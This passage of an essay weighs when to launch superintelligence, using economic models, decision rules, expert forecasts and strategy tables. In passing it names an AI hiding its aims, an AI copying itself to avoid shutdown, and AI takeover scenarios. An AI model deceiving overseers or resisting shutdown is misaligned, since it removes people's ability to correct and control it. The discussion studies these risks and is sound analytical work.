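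Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra luxuries do. If AI halves the death rate, Jones finds that even quite risk-averse people might accept an extinction risk of about 25%. A short calculation gives the same figure. If the death rate and the discount rate are both 1%, the value of a person's future is proportional to 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises it to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. A 75% chance of the longer life is then worth as much as being certain of the shorter one.

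So arguments for accepting a large risk, including those based on Bostrom's models, depend mostly on the hope of better medicine rather than general prosperity. If specialised AI could deliver much of the medical progress without superintelligence, we would lose far less by waiting.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers spending money on safety instead of giving up growth. American officials commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person, roughly $90,000. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending more than 5% of GDP annually.

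Research might remove only part of the risk, or none. But spending 1% of GDP for 20 years would cost about $18,000 per person, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of death by just 0.18 percentage points. Jones concludes that spending at least this much is usually justified, even if only people alive today are counted. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that no amount of money would reduce it, could still disagree.

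### If future generations count

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion about delay in *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 essay that counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity survives and spreads through space, it could last for billions of years. Every year of delay wastes resources that could have supported enormous numbers of people, but extinction would waste all of those resources. One percent of even a billion years is ten million years, so the essay concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

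In the stopping formula, m0 is the rate at which existing people die if only they count. If all future people count equally, individual deaths matter much less to the timing, and m0 becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's future. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and that a successful launch would remove it. With k = 0.1, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 19% to about 1%, and the wait grows from 9.5 years to about 39.

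A danger other than AI can therefore limit how long it is worth waiting, even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. If the world faced a 1% chance each year of destroying itself in some other way, by the same formula it would be best to launch after 17 years, at a risk of about 9%. Waiting is much more attractive if the world can stay reasonably safe in the meantime.

Caring about future people, even less than about existing people, also makes a large difference to how long it would be worth waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 shortens existing people's expected remaining life by about 11%, but reduces the chance of extinction from 19% to 6%. Many people might accept that trade-off without believing that future generations count equally.

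The two views also differ about what makes a catastrophe bad. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his model could instead represent the expected share of humanity that dies. A 20% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 20% of people. For anyone who cares about later generations, the chance of extinction is much worse, because if only 20% of people died, the survivors could rebuild.

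The forum post *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects the case for delay, which it traces to *Astronomical Waste*. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, judge AI by a different standard from the one people use for housing, medicine or war, because AI could end human existence, and the post objects to this special treatment. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic of longtermism argued that most people care mainly about themselves and their families. The critic cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not initially find human extinction uniquely bad.

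Others in the same discussion replied that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. Both sides can be right about what people do, because people can care less about the future than about their own children and still care a great deal about whether there is a future. In the models, a much longer wait becomes worthwhile once that concern has even modest weight.

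### What does the surgery comparison leave out?

Haggstrom is surprised that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to establish longtermism, focuses on existing people. He also complains that Bostrom can disown the conclusions as mere calculations while the paper still encourages people to hurry. Bostrom told critics in the online discussion that he would not defend caring only about existing people as the correct moral view. He thinks this perspective may be one part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers can learn something by examining each part separately.

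This is a fair defence of the calculations but a weaker one of how the paper presents them. The paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only from the chosen perspective, and a hurried reader could easily miss the restriction. One commenter imagined earlier generations reasoning the same way and risking humanity's survival for a slim hope of immortality. If ten generations in a row had each accepted a 19% risk of extinction, humanity would have had about a 12% chance of surviving them all.

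The models also leave out things people want besides longer and better lives. Haggstrom expects most people to refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Nobody has tested that guess, but people may reasonably want their children to grow up in a world they recognise, or want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, though his argument covers only relatives who are already alive. He argues that this concern roughly cancels out, because grandparents would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'.

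Several commenters questioned the assumption about life extension. Some asked why people should gamble on superintelligence when they could invest in anti-ageing research or in cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would make a longer wait attractive, but noted that very few people sign up for cryonics and that longevity research has advanced slowly so far.

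Bostrom's paper includes a version in which the death rate falls to its post-superintelligence level before the launch. If the system already exists, with an initial risk of 50% and slow safety progress after the first burst, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 with a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 with a rate of 1.5%. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence. People deciding now would need that estimate to know how much they would lose from a long delay.

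Death may not be the worst result either. One commenter warned that people who controlled an aligned superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models assign a value of zero to everything after a failed launch, but a future worse than death would need a negative value. He does mention, however, that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. The tolerable chance of misalignment would then be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. A full calculation would need to include both possibilities, and nobody has good estimates for either.

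The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, while a company or government that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Haggstrom thinks unanimous consent would be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He calls Bostrom's silence on the subject elitist.

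Bostrom answered a similar objection in the online discussion by saying that philosophers can work out which launch date would serve people's interests without settling who has the right to choose it, just as a surgeon can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know whether to push for an earlier or later date. But the best date differs from person to person, because the old and sick generally have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Patients can each decide about their own operation, whereas everyone would have to live with the same launch date.

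## Why is this harder than an ordinary policy choice?

Governments often make bad choices for millions of people, but they can recover from most of them. A city that wants to charge drivers to enter its centre can try the charge for six months, measure the traffic, compensate shopkeepers who lose customers, and abolish the charge if it doesn't work. A decision about superintelligence could rule out all of these remedies.

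Pilots are useful because they limit the damage if a policy fails. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models how companies adopt AI and assumes that a company can abandon a pilot and lose only what it spent. Nobody could promise this for a trial of superintelligence, because the main danger is that people would be unable to end it. Developers can run pilots with weaker AI, but they disagree about how much they can learn from the results about stronger systems.

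*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) points out that people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and wars by trial and error. These disasters left survivors who could do better next time, but an extinction would not. Bostrom adds that people may find it hard to take the risk of such a disaster seriously because they have never seen one.

The remedies that remain depend on the kind of disaster.

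| Remedy | After a disaster people can recover from | After lock-in | After extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | People learn what went wrong | People may see the mistake but lack the power to correct it | Nobody survives to learn |
| Compensation | Those responsible can pay the victims | Victims depend on the goodwill of whoever holds power | Nobody survives to pay or be paid |
| Repeal | A later government can reverse the policy | Nobody can reverse it | Nobody can reverse it |

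Two strategies with the same overall chance of disaster can therefore differ greatly, depending on which kind of disaster they risk.

### What else sets superintelligence apart?

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, list other unusual features of the problem. They ask how superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those were before, and don't argue for one set of values. For example, people who disagree about how much governments should redistribute might all want more redistribution if it cost almost nothing. Several of the features make a permanent mistake more likely or harder to prevent, though permanence isn't a separate item on their list.

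One difficulty is that countries may fail to cooperate. Rivals may neglect safety in a race, or new technology may make it cheap to destroy humanity, and no country can prevent either on its own. Lower existential risk is also what economists call a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including countries that contribute nothing, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others.

Superintelligence would also endanger people who had no part in building it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Nobody could compensate her after her death, so they suggest compensating people for the risk by promising everyone a share of the benefits if the launch succeeds. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year.

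This would make the gamble fairer without making it safer, and the girl would get nothing if the launch killed her. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that applying the idea too broadly might lead innovators to give up useful experiments, because they would have to pay for the risks they imposed but get no reward for the benefits they brought to others.

Events may also move faster than governments can respond. Countries often take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Bostrom and colleagues think governments may need to change constitutions and impose global rules much faster than that, or else slow AI development until ordinary procedures can keep up. They would have to act in a situation so unfamiliar that many of their usual assumptions might be wrong.

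Even consent might stop protecting people, because an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything could get them to agree to a deal that harmed them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's consent might count only if they had a qualified AI adviser.

Some of these problems call for opposite remedies. To prevent a catastrophic failure of cooperation, Bostrom and colleagues want someone to be able to stabilise the world in time, perhaps through intensive global surveillance or a single world authority. They also want to keep power from becoming too concentrated. But an authority strong enough to impose emergency measures on the whole world could make its own mistakes permanent.

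### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Economists have studied irreversible choices for decades, often using the example of wild land. A government that dams a valley can't get the original valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later. If it will learn more about the valley in the meantime, being able to wait has its own value, called option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting a project, and Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year.

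*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows how to calculate option value. This is the average result for someone who learns the facts before choosing, minus the average result of the best choice made without them. It can't be negative, because a person who learns the facts is free to ignore them, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, ignored option value and just used averages.

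The same method works for superintelligence. Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, a failed one 0, and never launching 60. The risk of failure is either 5% or 50%, and the two are equally likely. The average risk is 27.5%, so launching now has an expected value of 72.5.

Now suppose that waiting would reveal the true risk, but that lives lost and benefits delayed in the meantime would reduce the value by 4. If the risk turned out to be 5%, launching would be worth 95. If it turned out to be 50%, launching would be worth only 50, so it would be better never to launch and to keep the 60. The average of 95 and 60 is 77.5, which exceeds the 72.5 from launching now by 5, the option value. Subtracting the 4 lost by waiting leaves 73.5, slightly more than launching now.

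These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two conditions for waiting to be useful. First, the information must be able to change the decision. If the possible risks were 5% and 35%, launching would be better than never launching in both cases, so finding out which was true would be worth nothing. Second, waiting must be likely enough to produce the information. In the original example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of learning the true risk is above 80% (4 ÷ 5).

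Greater uncertainty can make waiting more valuable. If the possible risks were 0% and 55%, the average would still be 27.5%, but the option value would rise from 5 to 7.5. Tewari finds the same pattern for companies. When AI's future is less certain, waiting and running pilots become more valuable, while the value of committing now stays the same.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original analysis assumes information arrives with time, whether or not the project goes ahead. Research on existing models could provide some information about AI this way. But if people could learn the true risk only by building stronger systems, a halt would lose 4 and reveal nothing. Waiting would then be worth 68.5, less than launching.

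### Waiting can be permanent too

So far the example assumes that people who wait can always launch later. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that waiting leaves the world at 60 for good, perhaps because a temporary ban becomes permanent. Waiting is then worth 71.75 (0.9 × 77.5 + 0.1 × 60 − 4), and launching now is better again. The two choices are equal in value when the chance of getting stuck is about 5.7%. Someone who argues for waiting therefore has to consider how the wait would end.

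Bans, institutions and international deals can be hard to reverse. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, for example when people invest in equipment that has only one use. A halt that dismantled chip factories would be slow to reverse.

AI could also make political arrangements last much longer. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes how an advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, using backups of itself to check that its goals had not changed. Even a short period in power could then have permanent effects. A dictator might use ten years in office to secure another twenty, and by then have AI that could keep the regime in power forever.

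Ordinary-looking reforms could be just as hard to undo. Bostrom and colleagues consider what would happen if a democracy gave the vote to digital minds, AIs that deserve moral consideration. These minds could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters, and might then block any attempt to repeal the law.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, suggest that major treaties should expire unless their members renew them. This would help end a ban that was no longer needed. But it would also give any member a regular chance to end a halt that was still necessary, which may be why the draft halt treaty has no expiry date.

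Waiting can also make a good agreement harder to reach. Nobody knows now which company or country would build superintelligence first, so most have reason to promise to share the benefits, much as people buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down. Once the winner is obvious, it has much less reason to sign. An early agreement on sharing could therefore be valuable even if governments delayed the decision to launch.

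Reversibility is a matter of degree, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* explains. It depends on whether an action's effects would fade without continued support, and on whether people could undo them by trying. A voluntary pledge between companies would probably fade without support. An inspection agency might last without support, but its members could vote to close it. The effects of launching a superintelligence might last no matter what people did.

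### Four rules for choosing

The calculations above use expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. Some people would instead apply the precautionary principle, try to minimise their worst regret, or follow Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome. The table applies all four rules to the example, leaving out the chance that waiting becomes permanent.

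| Measure | Launch now | Wait, then launch only if the risk is 5% | Never launch | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 72.5 | 73.5 | 60 | Wait |
| Worst possible result (strict precaution) | 0 | −4 | 60 | Never launch |
| Worst regret | 10 | 4 | 35 | Wait |
| Chance of an acceptable outcome, if 60 is acceptable | 72.5% | 97.5% | 100% | Never launch |
| Chance of an acceptable outcome, if 60 is not acceptable | 72.5% | 47.5% | 0% | Launch now |

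**Expected value** can favour extreme gambles if the prize is large enough. If a successful launch were worth 10,000 instead of 100, launching with a 99% risk of failure would have an expected value of 100, more than never launching. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

One reply is to limit the value assigned to any future. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a peaceful world of a hundred billion free and happy people. They write that, by common sense, no better future could justify giving up a guarantee of this one for a 99.9% risk of extinction. But the highest acceptable risk then depends on where the limit is set. In the example, with never launching still worth 60, that risk is 40% if success can be worth at most 100, and 94% if the limit is 1,000.

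**The precautionary principle** has many versions. Under a strict one, nobody may do something that could cause a catastrophe until they have shown it is safe. This would forbid a launch even at a 5% risk, so there would be no point in giving up 4 to learn the true risk.

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a milder approach in 1979, a "heuristics of fear". Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, summarises it as giving disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. One way to do this in the example is to double every chance of failure. Launching now would then be worth 45, never launching 60 and waiting 71, so waiting would be best.

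The main objection to strict precaution is that it could forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each may carry some risk of catastrophe. Without superintelligence, the world might still suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and the enforcers of a ban might become permanent tyrants. Supporters of the strict rule can reply that whoever creates a potential new danger should have to prove it safe. The milder version avoids the problem by having people compare the dangers, but they still have to agree on how much extra weight to give a catastrophe.

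**Minimising the worst regret** means picking the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. A choice's regret is how much less it is worth than the best choice, given the true risk. If the risk is 5%, launching is worth 95, waiting 91 and never launching 60, so the regrets are 0, 4 and 35. If the risk is 50%, the three choices are worth 50, 56 and 60, so the regrets are 10, 4 and 0. This rule favours waiting, because its worst regret is 4, compared with 10 for launching and 35 for never launching.

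This method doesn't need a probability for each level of risk, which makes it attractive when experts disagree about the odds. It can also give a different answer from expected value. With a 10% chance that waiting becomes permanent, the worst regret from waiting rises to 7.5. That is still less than the 10 from launching now, so the method selects waiting, even though launching has the higher expected value.

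But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a crash programme would be worth 110 if the risk is low and 0 if it is high. Its worst regret is 60, so nobody trying to minimise worst regret would choose it. Yet including it raises the worst regret to 15 for launching now and 19 for waiting, so launching now becomes the best choice. Supporters can reply that people should compare only options they would seriously consider, but rivals may disagree about which those are.

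The answer also depends on when people measure regret. If they compare results after a launch has succeeded or failed, never launching has the smallest worst regret, at 40, compared with 60 for launching now and 64 for waiting.

**Bostrom's rule**, which he calls Maxipok, is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. In the example, the best choice under this rule depends on whether 60 counts as OK. If it does, never launching is best because it is certain to succeed; otherwise, launching now is best, even at an average risk of 27.5%. A world that could never build superintelligence might count as an existential catastrophe even if people lived well in it, because of the potential it had lost.

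MacAskill and Assadi object that futures are not simply good or worthless. They imagine a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but would also make the future 5% less valuable through permanent authoritarian control. If survival without this government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under Bostrom's rule, the government would still be the better choice because it makes survival certain.

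Bostrom has a partial answer, since he presented the rule as a rough guide for cases where likely futures are either very good or very bad. He also suggested that many reasonably good civilisations might improve until they were close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they would, because an immortal dictator might never learn what was good or might not care. One reader of Forethought's summary objected on more practical grounds that the rule assumes people know how to reduce existential risk, when they cannot agree whether to stop AI development or to continue and try to solve alignment before someone less careful builds superintelligence.

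### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

Physicists faced a similar decision before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. Some worried that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a chain reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Bostrom calls this test the first existential risk that people created. The disaster was physically impossible, but he argues that there was still a risk in the sense that matters for decisions, because people can act only on what they know.

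The physicists could not run a safe pilot test, so they relied on calculation. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report by three scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. They asked whether hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation. Where the physics was uncertain, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could have produced those temperatures.

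In a 1991 interview quoted by a Physics Forums user, the physicist Hans Bethe said the calculations on a runaway reaction had "put the question really at rest". The more cautious 1946 report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect one, but called for further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

That caution was reasonable because so many lives were at stake. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant 2,300 expected deaths. A complicated argument that a disaster is impossible can easily have at least a one-in-a-million chance of containing a serious mistake.

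Someone who believed in strict precaution might still have accepted the calculation, because the physicists had assumed the worst and found a margin of safety. They could do this because they knew which reactions to consider and how hot air loses energy. AI developers can't yet do the same for superintelligence, because they have no comparable theory of the aims that training produces. If developers assumed the worst about everything they didn't know, they would have to assume that the AI was hiding its aims.

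## How can anyone choose when experts disagree about the odds?

Nobody can calculate the danger from superintelligence the way physicists could calculate whether the first atomic bomb would set the air on fire, so anyone who wants a number has to rely on experts' judgement. Their estimates run from about one in a thousand to well over one in two.

### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the latest results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute questions regularly. In May and June 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. One question was about the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate was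 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

The forecasters were comparing two possible worlds rather than estimating the effect of a policy, so their forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold. They did write that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. But progress might be slow because AI is hard to build, and that world would be safer than one in which governments were holding back a technology that rivals could build in secret.

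A count of deaths also leaves out lock-in. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Superforecasters are more worried than experts about smaller disasters. They give a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public.

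The median of experts' forecasts leaves out a lot of doubt. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The median expert at the time gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, ten months later, in September 2026.

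Some current and former researchers at AI companies give much higher figures for extinction. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the risk above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because their timeframes differ and Williams's assumes that nothing is done to regulate or slow AI.

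AI models agree with one another much more closely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them the same question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. However, the models learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers are far from 241 independent opinions.

### Earlier surveys

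The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 round reached 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, report that between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% risk. Scher and colleagues cite the 38% figure in their case for a halt.

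The answer depends heavily on who responds. People at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question with a median between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. People who already think the danger is large are more likely to attend such events and choose such jobs.

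Experts also disagree about which dangers matter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025–2030, from a list of 24. Only 27% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* think the focus on extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy.

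From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

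| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
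| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | The same | 10% |

Wording can matter even more than the choice of people. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered with odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute told a reader that experts and superforecasters were probably less vulnerable to this effect, but nobody had yet measured by how much. Wording can also lead readers to misinterpret a result. According to the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's first report presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

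### Does the disagreement change what to do?

Even the lowest estimates may be high enough to settle some decisions. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the British nuclear industry treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a common rule in safety engineering is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

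The tournament's superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.38%. Spread over 78 years, that is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, about fifty times the level that the nuclear industry finds broadly acceptable. The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% in a world of rapid progress. Even if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, a person's annual risk of dying in it would be about 1 in 7,400, which the nuclear industry would not accept.

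So a government can fund safety research or inspections without settling the argument about the odds, but it has to take a view before choosing a halt that lasts for decades, because the halt would delay cures and prosperity and might bring dangers of its own. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure could reasonably support research and inspections but oppose the halt.

### Why did debate change so few minds?

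The tournament paid people for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds. Those who later discussed it online blamed the format. They had to argue through written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and replies could take more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, under better conditions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls between 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. At the start, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10% and the worried experts at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12%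 and 20%, and many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

The disagreement probably didn't come from misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's case well. Both sides also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried experts gave 88%. But the worried experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried experts and 30% for the sceptics.

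The two groups also had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The worried experts were thinking of the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. One reader of the study suggested that they had little choice, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented cannot point to examples from history. Another agreed but still sided with the sceptics, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade good forecasters is probably not strong enough.

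The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their views.

New evidence can leave such people far apart even when they all respond to it correctly. Suppose something happens that is five times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is otherwise. Under the standard rule for updating probabilities, each person should multiply their odds by five. The worried expert's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which become 5 to 4, or 56%. The sceptic's 0.12% becomes 0.6%. The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 55. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if AI is going to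 cause a catastrophe as it is otherwise.

### Would a good record of prediction help?

Greater accuracy so far is not enough to settle which group is right. By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%; an AI reached it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

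That favours the experts on AI, but both groups also expected more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. More importantly, people's accuracy had almost no relation to how likely they thought human extinction was.

A correct forecast about a mathematics contest is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Nobody has a track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because it can arrive only once, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by AI models under human direction. The report cites an analysis of 95 older predictions of that arrival, in which experts' forecasts looked no different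 from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to test. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, the result would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1, because they gave it a 99.88% chance and the worried experts gave it 80%. If it doesn't, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

### Two unknowns that change the best strategy

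Even people who agree on the overall risk can disagree about strategy, because the same risk can have different causes. One published comparison of three broad approaches covers how the choice between them depends on the difficulty of alignment and the time left before AI can do any job that a person could do remotely.

Under cooperation, national and international rules would help careful developers stay ahead, and their AI would protect the world against dangerous systems. This strategy falls between the light-touch path and a joint slowdown. A strategic advantage means the United States or a group of allies races to build aligned AI first. A moratorium halts development, at least until alignment improves. The table simplifies the comparison's conclusions.

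| | Less than 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | More than 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is easy** | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| **Alignment is moderately hard** | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperation with stricter oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperation |
| **Alignment is very hard** | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperation |

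If alignment is easy, the main dangers are misuse and rival powers, so it matters who builds the AI. If alignment is very hard, it makes no difference who builds the AI, because nobody can control it. In either case, ordinary regulation and research have time to work if superintelligence is decades away. If it is very close, even easy alignment may go wrong because developers have no time to apply what they know.

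The table unrealistically assumes that governments could carry out any of the three strategies and that the reader starts with no preference between them. The comparison itself rates cooperation as easiest to adopt and a moratorium as hardest. Someone who thinks a race would probably cause a war should favour a race less in every cell.

When nobody knows which cell describes the world, it also matters how easily a government can change strategy later. Governments that begin with cooperation can tighten the rules into a moratorium or start racing. A country that begins by racing will find it much harder to win back its rivals' trust. Moving from a moratorium to cooperation is possible, but if chips have kept improving during it, AI could advance very suddenly when work resumes.

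The time left is nearly as uncertain as the difficulty of alignment. Sarma and colleagues report that the median researcher in the 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now suggest the 2030s, and some company leaders expect it within the next few years. The scenarios in the right-hand column therefore look less likely than they once did. In the other two columns, the choice depends mostly on how difficult alignment is, which researchers understand least.

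### What is it worth to move to a better plan?

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) assigns probabilities to the options. The five plans are levels on Greenblatt's own scale of political will and are different from the lettered plans in *AI 2040*.

| Plan | Political will | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
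| B | The American government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company has limited computing power and little support | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody is trying | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements. They exclude the risks of war and human dictatorship, which some of the plans could increase.

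The overall risk is the sum of each plan's probability multiplied by the risk under that plan. A campaign that moved 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 6.8 points (0.10 × the 68-point difference in risk between them). Moving a single point would lower it by 0.68 points. If a takeover killed everyone, that would mean over 50 million fewer expected deaths in a world of just over eight billion people.

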